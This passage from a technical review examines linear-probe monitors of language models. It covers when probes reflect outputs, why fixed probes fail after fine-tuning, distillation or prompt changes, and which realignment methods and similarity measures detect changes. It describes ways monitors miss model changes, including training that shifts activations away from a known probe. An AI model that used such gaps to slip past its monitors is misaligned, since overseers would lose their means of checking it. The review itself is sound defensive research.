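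The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the model's activity into 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in each latent. Twelve latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The table shows the effect of removing different sets of 16 latents.

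| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest effect of small changes | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Latents that merely pointed the same way as the probe had little effect on the answers, but those that contributed most to its score, taking their activity into account, had nearly as much effect as the whole direction. A latent that is closely aligned with the probe but rarely active can't contribute much to the score or the answer. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reported a similar result for image classifiers in 2022. A unit's importance according to a probe was only weakly related to the harm done by removing it, and taking the unit's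 average activity into account improved the prediction of that harm.

In a test on 800 statements, removing the latents that ranked high on both lists changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40 to 33 per cent. These latents seem to have pushed the model towards answering "True", so removing them did not make it more honest.

Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic probe out of their main analysis because its weights depended heavily on the regularisation penalty. The probe's accuracy on its training data stayed between 98 and 100 per cent at every penalty strength they tried, but the 30 latents it weighted most heavily changed almost completely. Of the latents that were in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest penalty, only 7 per cent were there in both cases.

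### Probes that repeat the model's confidence

Some probes mostly pick up information that is already available from the model's output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) used linear probes to predict how wrong a language model's next-token predictions were. In GPT-2 Small, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the prediction error. This fell to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the magnitude of the activation vector. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 60 per cent of the correlation, with a range of 44 to 76 per cent.

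A probe's output can correlate strongly with confidence even if the probe's weights don't lie in the row space. The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small adjust confidence by writing into the effective null space, so a probe could track confidence through activity that the readout barely uses. Such a probe would still add little to a monitor that already had the output probabilities.

The remaining signal was useful in some models. In GPT-2 Small, a probe at layer 8 still had a correlation of 0.14 after Carmichael also controlled for a small network that predicted the error from the final layer. On question answering, Carmichael set a probe trained on Wikipedia text to flag 20 per cent of answers, and it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence had missed.

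Training can also remove this extra information while the model's predictions improve. In Pythia 1.4B, the correlation after the first set of controls fell from 0.314 at step 1,000 to 0.106 at the end of training, with the probe refitted at each checkpoint. Pythia 1B started at about the same correlation but ended at 0.246, although its predictions were slightly worse than the larger model's.

Carmichael attributes the difference to architecture, because all three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended near 0.10. But the correlations for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 0.313 and 0.093, even though the two models have the same numbers of layers, heads and dimensions. As Carmichael acknowledges, how a model is trained must matter too.

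### Distinctions that the answers do not express

A probe can disagree with a model's output when the probe's labels don't come from the model's own behaviour. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight language models questions about cause and effect. They trained a linear probe on questions where the prompt agreed with common sense, using the answer the prompt supported as the label. They then tested it on 80 questions where the prompt contradicted common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe was right at least 96.9 per cent of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

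When Ding and Zhang applied the final normalisation and readout directly to intermediate representations, the answers were right only 50 to 58 per cent of the time, so the information was not in a form that the readout could already use. But the model seemed to use a related direction, which they calculated from pairs of questions with cause and effect reversed. Removing this direction from layer 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B eliminated 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair, though pushing activity along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

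It is less certain what the probe detected. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly overlapped with the format of the question. They therefore wrote stricter questions that separated direct causes from mere correlations and from common causes. On these, the probe for Qwen 2.5 14B was always right, but so were the model's yes-or-no answers. This result supports the claim that the model represents causes, but it doesn't reproduce the gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers. Probes fitted to one phrasing of the questions also averaged only 67 per cent accuracy on other phrasings.

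The size of the gap depended on the question format. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26.3 per cent on the conflicting questions when it had to answer yes or no, but 98.8 per cent when it chose between two statements about which thing caused the other. As with Gemma's later digits, the same information can have almost no effect on one output and determine another. A probe can therefore detect a distinction that doesn't show up in a particular answer, even if it could show up in the model's answer to a different question.

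### How labels and penalties turn a probe

The earlier two-coordinate example, with readout W = (1, 0) and noise correlated at 0.8, shows how these choices combine. The regression weights are again (C + λI)⁻¹c, where C is the covariance matrix of the activity, c is its covariance with the label, and λ is now the penalty per example. When there are two classes, c is proportional to the difference between their average representations. The table gives the direction of the weights, scaled so that the larger one is 1.

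| Source of the labels | No penalty | λ = 1 | Very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | (1, 0) | (1, 0.59) | (1, 0.8) |
| Classes that differ only in the first coordinate | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Classes that differ only in the second coordinate | (−0.8, 1) | (−0.4, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the labels are the network's own outputs, an unpenalised probe matches the readout exactly, because the readout weights predict those labels without error. If the activity is Gaussian, the same is true when the label is only the sign of the output, as with a yes-or-no answer. A penalty shifts some of the probe's weight onto the correlated second coordinate, so the probe's direction differs from the readout's.

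With independent labels, a penalty moves the probe towards the readout if the classes differ in a coordinate that the readout uses, and further into the null space if they differ in one that it does not use. Labels for monitoring usually describe the prompt, for example whether it is harmful, so fitting does not move these probes towards the readout unless the network also uses that property to produce its output.

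A very strong penalty makes the probe's weights proportional to c. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied points in nearly the same direction, because it comes from regressing the activity on the labels instead of the labels on the activity. This may be why removing that direction affected the answers. The intermediate penalties that Emneby and colleagues used also moved their probes towards c, which in both networks brought the probes closer to directions that control the output.

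But a penalty strong enough to do this may also suppress the signal that makes a probe useful. Carmichael found that the information about errors that the model's confidence doesn't provide lay in directions with little variance, where a penalty shrinks the weights most. A stronger penalty could therefore give a monitor more influence over the model's answers but less information beyond what those answers already contain.

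## Do fixed probes notice when a model is updated?

A company that monitors a language model with a probe may update the model many times without retraining the probe. In experiments from 2026, fixed probes often lost accuracy after fine-tuning but rarely after compression. A fixed probe that stays accurate is only weak evidence that the model hasn't changed inside, because some probes kept their AUC while the direction separating the two classes rotated by more than 30 degrees.

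### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan applied twelve kinds of update to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Five used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Six used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, a set of small low-rank matrices, to add to them. The three LoRA adapters were for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter both separate from the model's weights and merged into them. The twelfth update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

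The probes covered harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal (whether a request is really unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one). For each property and each of six layers, Duan fitted five probes to different subsets of the training prompts, froze them, and compared their AUC on the same held-out prompts before and after each update. Three of the quantised versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells (combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe). Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the updates.

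| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
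| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantised versions, 1.9 per cent of cells dropped by 0.05 or more. Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the drops came from the change in weights, not from how the model was run.

The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 720 LoRA cells come from three adapters on two models, and the merged cells reuse the same adapters. When Duan retrained the safety adapter from other random starting points, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so at least that adapter's result doesn't depend on one unusual training run.

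Probe performance depended about as much on the property being detected as on the update. Large drops occurred in 57.1 per cent of cells for personal information, 35.9 per cent for harmfulness, 21.0 per cent for high-stakes situations and 7.9 per cent for refusal. These differences may arise partly because one adapter, in both its forms, retrained how the model handles personal information. But another adapter retrained refusals, and the refusal probes stayed comparatively accurate. Duan suggests that details such as a phone number may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily, but did not test this.

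AUC can also understate the practical loss. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts that a probe could catch at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. A monitor that must keep false alarms rare depends on the extreme end of the scores, which contributes little to the AUC.

Duan used information available before the update, such as the property, the layer and the shape of the two classes in the original model, to partly predict which probes would fail. For kinds of update left out of training, predicted and actual changes in AUC had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for the best lookup table of past averages. The advantage was much smaller when a whole model was left out, which is unsurprising with only two models.

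### What a drop in AUC reveals

If a fixed probe's AUC drops after an update, the representations have moved along the probe's direction, by different amounts for different inputs. An equal shift for all inputs would leave their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The drop doesn't measure how far the representations moved in total, because the probe's score depends only on their position along that one direction.

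The drops also don't show that fixed probes detect changes that are invisible in the outputs. Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, and the probes could have been responding to the same changes a user would see. Quantisation is a closer test, because its designers try to preserve the outputs. Probe scores changed little under quantisation. The representations may have barely moved, or they may have moved mostly in directions the probes don't read. Duan's benchmark measures the scores and not how far the representations moved, so it can't distinguish these two explanations.

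Shire and Kim's experiments show that a probe's AUC can stay nearly constant after a model update while its scores shift enough to change the false-alarm rate substantially. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed when they replaced the model with another publicly released version. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes counted as stale by Duan's criteria. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in another. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent.

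If the scores of harmless prompts were Gaussian, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations would cause that increase. In practice, the spread of the scores changed as well as their average. A formula using both the average and the spread predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, but in only 17 of the 22 cases where the rate had changed appreciably.

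Eight of the ten increases occurred in the first of the study's two phases, which contained only half the comparisons. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so we can't tell which difference led to more increases in the first phase.

### Probes that survive a rotation

A probe can still work after heavier training than Duan's. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for unsafe requests to four 7- to 32-billion-parameter base models (models trained only to predict text). He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

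The prompts came from XSTest, which contains safe and unsafe requests that share the same alarming words, such as a safe question about killing a computer process and an unsafe one about killing a person. Tsatsos defined each model's safety direction as the average representation of the unsafe prompts minus that of the safe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, and chat training by 17.1 to 33.6 degrees. The probes' AUC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a separate benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

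A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the classes differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.6) in the updated model. The direction between them has rotated by 31 degrees, but a probe with weights (1, 0) ignores the added difference in the second coordinate. Its outputs for the two classes still differ by 1, and it separates them as well as before.

A refitted probe could use the added difference too, so Tsatsos also compared the fixed probes with probes trained on each successor. If the classes were round clouds of equal size and the fixed probe lost separation only through the rotation, it would keep a share cos θ of the refitted probe's separation, where θ is the angle of rotation. That share would be 82 to 86 per cent for the distilled models, but the fixed probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. Tsatsos takes this as consistent with some of the rotation lying in directions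 the probe does not detect. Weak refitted probes could also explain the high shares, because a probe fitted to a few hundred prompts in thousands of dimensions falls short of the best one. The comparison also covers only four models.

Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction. So the whole representation had changed considerably, even though the AUC stayed almost the same.

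The threshold didn't carry over as well as the ranking did. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the probes raised false alarms 29 to 42 per cent of the time on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent of the time on the distilled ones. An owner would have noticed the update from the change in the number of alarms, as in Shire and Kim's comparisons.

These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Duan's refusal prompts also came from XSTest, and fine-tuning disturbed the refusal probes least. Tsatsos also averaged each prompt's last eight tokens, whereas Duan used only the last, and this may have made the representation steadier.

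The size or family of the model may matter too. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on invented documents, a method for changing what a model treats as true. They took probes fitted to the unmodified models for the truth of factual statements, and used them to distinguish statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The fixed probes' AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B and from 0.84 to 0.82 in Llama-3.3-70B.

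Llama's answers nevertheless changed a great deal. Before training, the average probability it gave to something being real was 86.5 points higher for real people, companies and objects than for famous fictional ones. Training on the documents reduced this gap to 50.3 points. The fixed probes' AUC barely reflected this change, though anyone could have found it by asking the model questions. The probes may still have read the representation correctly, because AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. Real things may have continued to rank above fictional ones in both the probes' scores and the model's answers, but by a smaller margin.

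For Qwen, Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage to the fixed probes' performance by training the base model on the documents and then adding the resulting weight change to the chat model. With this method, the probes' AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.65. How much the same documents disturb a probe can evidently depend on which weights the training starts from.

### When only the prompt changes

A fixed probe can also fail when the model's weights haven't changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 2 2B to give online comments labels such as toxic, obscene and threatening. The study kept the weights frozen and adapted the model to the task in three ways: searching for a better text prompt, learning vectors to insert at the input, and learning vectors for the attention heads in every layer to attend to.

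The probes predicted a comment's labels from the representation at the end of the prompt. With the original instruction, their F1 score (a measure of the overlap between predicted and true labels, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 to 0.83. With the adapted prompts, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.73. Refitting the probes raised it to between 0.74 and 0.80, so a linear classifier could still predict the labels from the representation.

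An owner can't tell from a fixed probe's failure whether the model has learned its task or has just been given a longer prompt. When Aleksandrov and colleagues padded the original prompt to the same length without adapting it to the task, the fixed probes degraded in a similar way. Padding also made the model slightly worse at labelling, whereas the three adaptations made it better, so this is not a pure false alarm, in which the model's behaviour would stay the same.

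Much of the movement was common to all the comments. At layer 6, the average shift accounted for 95 per cent of the squared movement caused by padding and 96 to 98 per cent of that caused by the adaptations. At layer 18, these shares were 48 per cent and 57 to 68 per cent. The shared shift may explain part of the drop in F1, because F1 depends on a cut-off and such a shift can push every comment to the same side of it.

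The average shift also contributed little to the improvement in behaviour. When the researchers added the average shift caused by the learned attention vectors to the representation at the end of the original prompt, they recovered about 2 per cent of the improvement, the same as with a random shift of equal length. In a second test, they took pairs of adapted models and, for each comment, shifted one model's late-layer representation by its difference from the other's. This closed 83 to 92 per cent of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions. The changes that affected the models' output were specific to each input, and a probe that reacts mainly to the shared shift will react to almost any change of context.

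### Refitting and realignment

When fine-tuning made Duan's probes perform worse, the updated models usually still contained the information the probes were meant to detect. Probes refitted to those models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC in the 42 cells Duan checked. Refitting requires labelled prompts, so Duan also tried a repair that doesn't need them.

The repair runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a matrix that maps the new representations back onto the old ones. The old probe is then applied to the mapped representations, which is equivalent to giving it new weights without using labels. If the update had been an exact compensated change, the best matrix would undo it.

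Duan tested the repair on 216 cells, and it succeeded in all 111 that were stale enough to need it. Success meant regaining at least half of the lost AUC or ending with an AUC above 0.70. The second condition is lenient, since about 70 per cent of the probes with large drops after fine-tuning had never fallen below 0.70. The averages are more convincing. For personal information, updates had lowered the probes' AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations, and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes much worse.

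Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes in small language models fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that probes moved between separately trained copies of a model didn't work at all. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of representations, restored the probes in all nine cases.

Dingeto then restricted the map in three of these cases. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Changes of rank 1 or 4, which can alter the representation along only one or four directions, recovered almost nothing. A change of rank 16 to 64 that was not a rotation, and so altered lengths and angles, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Drift in these models therefore involved more than the free rotation of a hidden layer that Braun and colleagues' algebra allows. But only one of the three cases was a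 model that had trained further. The other two compared separately trained models, so the share recovered by rotation is at best a rough guide to what an update does.

Realignment cannot bring back information that the network has stopped representing linearly, because a linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe. In another of Dingeto's experiments, Pythia-160M trained with extra outputs that rewarded it for keeping the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read. Probes for these words had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Dingeto then removed the extra outputs and continued ordinary training for 2,000 steps. Even probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to between 0.79 and 0.81, close to the level of a model that never had the extra outputs, so no linear map could have restored the old probes to their original AUC.

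*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that training can also shift a model's activations away from what a known probe detects, while a newly trained probe can still separate the classes.

Even when realignment restores a probe's ability to rank prompts, its old alarm threshold may no longer work. When Shire and Kim realigned their models with penalised linear regression, the AUC held up, but the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was off its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a pure rotation, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. This is probably because penalised regression produces predictions that vary less than the real activity, which pulls in the extreme scores where the threshold lies, while a rotation keeps the overall spread. Resetting the threshold on stored prompts known to be harmless, without realigning the representations,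 was simpler and brought the average false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

### Relative coordinates

The repairs so far begin after the model has changed. One could instead give the probe an input that changes less. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between the model's activity on that input and its activity on a fixed set of other prompts, called anchors. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, however wide the model is. Their "global" version joins the activity from several layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

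They fitted probes to detect unsafe XSTest prompts in two Qwen 2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the range of average drops in AUC across these four updates, in hundredths.

| Probe | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Angles to anchors, one layer | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
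| Angles to anchors, six layers joined | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The standard probes lost much more performance here than in Tsatsos's experiment, although both used XSTest prompts, so using XSTest doesn't by itself protect a probe from such losses. The global probes were clearly the most stable, but some of their advantage may come from combining six layers rather than from using angles. The standard probes read only one layer at a time, and angles measured at a single layer helped with the smaller model but hurt with the larger one.

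The experiments don't support one possible geometric explanation, that a probe that reads angles between representations ignores an update that rotates them all. Suppose an input has the representation (1, 0) and an anchor has (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. If an update rotates everything by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), and the angle is the same. But the probe has to use the anchor's representation from the updated model. If it uses the old vector, (1, 1), the angle falls to zero.

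Bakker and Louizos used the anchors' old vectors for the results in the table. When they processed the anchors again with the updated model, the global probes did about as well in some settings and worse in others, with losses of up to 6.5 on the smaller model. So the global probes' stability doesn't seem to come from cancelling a rotation. It also depended on using the angles themselves. Replacing each angle with its cosine, which contains the same information, raised the global probes' losses on the smaller model to between 6.3 and 7.7.

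In the same coordinates, a probe trained on one model can work on another that was trained independently, but not reliably. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem transferred fairly well among four models, with an AUC of 0.78. On a fifth, GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.79, so the fixed probe missed information that was available in that model.

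Even if relative coordinates worked as the geometry suggests, they would make a probe less sensitive to some changes that matter. If an update rotates an entire layer and the updated model processes the anchors again, every angle stays the same, whether or not the later weights have changed to compensate. If they haven't, the network's outputs may be very different, but a probe that uses that layer's angles would give exactly the same scores as before.

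## Which measurements detect the changes that probes miss?

Anyone with both versions of a model can measure a change without a probe by running the same inputs through both and calculating the distance between their representations at a given layer. The distance is zero only if the representations are identical, so it detects any change at that layer on those inputs. This method needs no labels, but it requires the old model or its stored activations, and almost any update will produce a nonzero distance. Other measurements reduce the representations to numbers that are easier to store or interpret, but each misses some changes.

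### Random directions

A random direction is very unlikely to lie in the readout's row space, so it responds to most null-space changes. If a representation with d dimensions moves by δ, the score along a direction a changes by a·δ. When the weights of a are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, this change has variance ‖δ‖²/d, so averaging d(a·δ)² over many such directions estimates the squared distance that the representation moved. With 256 directions, the typical error of this estimate is √(2/256), or about 9 per cent, whatever the number of dimensions. A monitor could therefore store 256 scores per input instead of 4,096 activations and use them to estimate how far each representation had moved.

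Chandrasekhar and Melnyk used random directions to test whether a network's representations come to reflect how hard each input is. The idea came from a method for predicting points on a sphere. The network in that method has four outputs, and the sum of two of them doesn't affect the training loss. The sum still changes because the layers beneath it are learning, so it might pick up information about the task.

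They trained networks on three tasks: estimating which way the surface faces at each pixel of an indoor photograph, sorting small images into 100 categories, and filling in the masked centre of an image. For each task, they trained five networks from different random seeds. For each network, they drew 256 random directions and kept them fixed throughout training. They measured an input's difficulty by the fully trained network's error on it. In a strict version of the test, they removed the readout's row space from both the directions and the representations, then divided by the lengths of what remained.

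The table shows how the strict measures changed from the start of training to the end, in thousandths. Linear alignment is roughly the share of the representations' squared size that varies linearly with difficulty. Nonlinear alignment measures whether inputs with similar scores have similar difficulty. R² is the share of the variance in difficulty that a single score predicts on new inputs, and is negative when the prediction is worse than guessing the average difficulty. The last column is for a probe refitted at each checkpoint to predict difficulty from the whole representation.

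| Task | Linear alignment | Nonlinear alignment | R², one random direction | R², refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface direction | 16.8 → 16.0 | 9.3 → 14.8 | 17.1 → 51.8 | 97 → 190 |
| Classification | 2.3 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 1.3 | −1.2 → −0.9 | 5 → 189 |
| Filling in images | 0.6 → 9.4 | 0.6 → 4.9 | 0.8 → 10.3 | 64 → 201 |

Several measures rose in the two regression tasks, so information about difficulty built up where the readout could not detect it. But the effects are small. At the largest strict R², one random direction predicts about 5 per cent of the variance in difficulty.

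In classification, accuracy rose from 1 to 71 per cent during training, so the representations must have changed a great deal. A refitted probe predicted difficulty far better at the end of training than at the start, but the rank correlation between difficulty and scores along random directions hardly changed, falling from 0.069 to 0.044. The scores themselves presumably changed, and an owner who compared them input by input would have noticed, but one who tracked only their correlation with difficulty would have missed almost all of the change.

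Chandrasekhar and Melnyk suggest that the loss function may explain the difference between the tasks, though they did not test this. A network trained on squared error minimizes its loss by outputting the average of the possible targets, so its output doesn't need to express uncertainty, whereas a classifier's probabilities do. Unrestricted random directions showed the same pattern across the three tasks, so the size of the null space is not the reason for the difference.

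The unrestricted linear measure for surface direction rose from 23.6 to 30.9, but the strict one did not rise. The strict version divides representations by their length and removes the readout's row space, and Chandrasekhar and Melnyk attribute the difference to the two steps combined. In their controls, however, dividing by length was enough to eliminate the rise (a change of −0.9), while removing the row space left it intact (+9.3). The rise therefore seems to have come from the lengths of the representations. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk also used the fully trained readout's null space at every checkpoint, so early in training these directions may not have been null for the network's readout at the time.

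### Directions that the old model never used

An owner could also watch the directions in which the old model had no activity at all, since any activity there after an update must be new. Pandey (2025), in *Zero-Direction Probing*, develops this idea mathematically, without experiments. If the rows of Ĥ are the new model's activations and the columns of V₀ are k perpendicular directions that the old model's activations never used, the leakage is

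‖ĤV₀‖² / ‖Ĥ‖²,

the share of the new activity's squared size that lies in the formerly silent directions. For the old model it is zero.

These silent directions differ from the readout's null space because later layers may respond strongly to a direction that the old model never used, as they did to the dormant coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Leakage can therefore change the output a lot or not at all. The measure also misses any change that stays within the directions already in use, such as swapping two active coordinates.

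Pandey derives an alarm threshold by treating the new activations as Gaussian noise spread evenly over all d dimensions, so that k silent directions would hold a share of about k/d. With 1,000 dimensions, 100 silent directions and 10,000 tokens, the threshold is about 0.10. An update could then move nearly a tenth of the activity into silent directions without triggering the alarm, which seems far too permissive when the old model's share was zero. A threshold based on the old model's measured leakage on fresh text would be more sensible. That leakage won't be zero, because real activations rarely leave a direction empty and a new topic may use directions that the first sample of text did not.

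One of Pandey's theorems is also too strong. According to it, any leakage implies that the smallest eigenvalue of the change's Gram matrix is positive, which would mean that the change has some component in every direction. But an update can add activity along one silent direction and leave the others unchanged. The inequality in the proof supports the claim only for the largest eigenvalue.

### Measures that ignore rotation

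Comparing coordinates directly makes sense for two versions of one model, but two networks trained separately may have hidden layers that are rotated relative to each other. Researchers therefore developed similarity measures that ignore rotation. Let X and Y hold the activity of two networks for the same inputs, with one row per neuron, one column per input, and each neuron's average subtracted. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in the linear form that Kornblith and colleagues proposed, is

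‖XYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the networks agree completely, up to scale, on the dot products between inputs. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as a summary of whether two representations agree about which inputs are similar. The Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖Y − RX‖² over all rotations and reflections R, usually after scaling X and Y to size 1. A third family, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the most strongly correlated directions in the two networks. Basic CCA ignores every invertible linear map, so it can't detect the uneven stretching that the other two can.

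In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested how much of a representation they could delete before each measure detected the change. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured distance exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. To see how much useful information was lost, they also fitted a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. The probe was 80 per cent accurate before any components were deleted.

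| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA reacts so late because the largest components dominate it. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and an update deletes the second. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.99995, while the scaled Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.01. If the readout used only the second coordinate, this update would destroy the output. This could be a serious problem in language models, where a few massive activations are far larger than the rest. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports the same bias towards dominant components in comparisons of brain recordings with models.

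Weighted CCA was the most sensitive measure, but it also produced false positives. For two BERT models that differed only in their random seed, it measured a larger distance between their seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA and Procrustes distance did better on this test.

These detection thresholds probably understate how sensitive the measures can be for a model's owner. Ding and colleagues needed a high threshold because networks trained from different seeds differ anyway. Two copies of the same model have a distance of zero on the same inputs, so even a tiny CKA distance is evidence of a change. Ordinary CKA can overstate similarity when there are few inputs, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, but an unbiased version corrects this.

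It is harder to say whether these measures detect what probes miss, because Ding and colleagues partly used probes to judge them. In two of their four benchmarks, a measure scores well if its distances track differences in probe accuracy. The other two are more informative. One compared 100 BERT models fine-tuned from different seeds. The models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on sentences designed to expose a faulty shortcut. The rank correlation between differences in this accuracy and distances measured on ordinary sentences was 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA, so the measures detected differences that ordinary test scores did not show. In the other benchmark, which also varied the pretraining seed, no correlation exceeded 0.25.

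A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), covers 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and six tests. Two tests check whether a measure tracks differences in the networks' predictions or accuracy. The other four check whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on different labels, on misleading shortcuts or with different amounts of data augmentation, and whether it scores nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. None of the six tests involves a change designed to leave the outputs the same, so a measure that does well on them could still miss a null-space change.

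Ignoring rotation is useful for comparing separately trained networks, and it prevents false alarms when a layer rotates and later weights compensate. But the measured similarity is just as high when the later weights have not compensated, a weakness that relative coordinates share in theory. For two versions of one model, an owner can calculate both the plain distance and the Procrustes distance. If the plain distance is large and the Procrustes distance is close to zero, most of the movement is a rotation, a reflection, a constant shift, a uniform change of scale or some combination of these. The owner then has to test the model's outputs to find out whether the movement matters.

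### A worked comparison

Suppose a readout and a probe both have weights (1, 0), and four inputs have the representations (2, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−2, 0). We can compare three updates, each starting from these representations. The first changes the second coordinates to 1, −1, −1 and 1. The second changes them all to 3. The third swaps the two coordinates of each representation.

| Measurement | Uneven change | Constant shift | Swap |
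|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the fixed probe | Unchanged | Unchanged | All become 0 |
| Average squared distance moved | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Length of the average difference | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Scores along a random direction, say (0.6, 0.8) | Move by 0.8 | Move by 2.4 | Move by 0.2 or 0.4 |
| Leakage into the silent direction | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, scaled | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

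The probe misses the uneven change completely, but CKA and the Procrustes distance detect it. The leakage also detects it, but its value of 0.29 is below Pandey's alarm threshold, which would be at least 0.5 here. The similarity measures miss the constant shift because they subtract each neuron's average first. The average difference detects the shift but misses the uneven change because the movements cancel out.

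The first two updates never affect the output. The swap leaves it unchanged if the readout changes to (0, 1), and otherwise sets it to zero for every input. The measurements in the table are the same in both cases because none depends on the new readout.

### Finding out what a model learned

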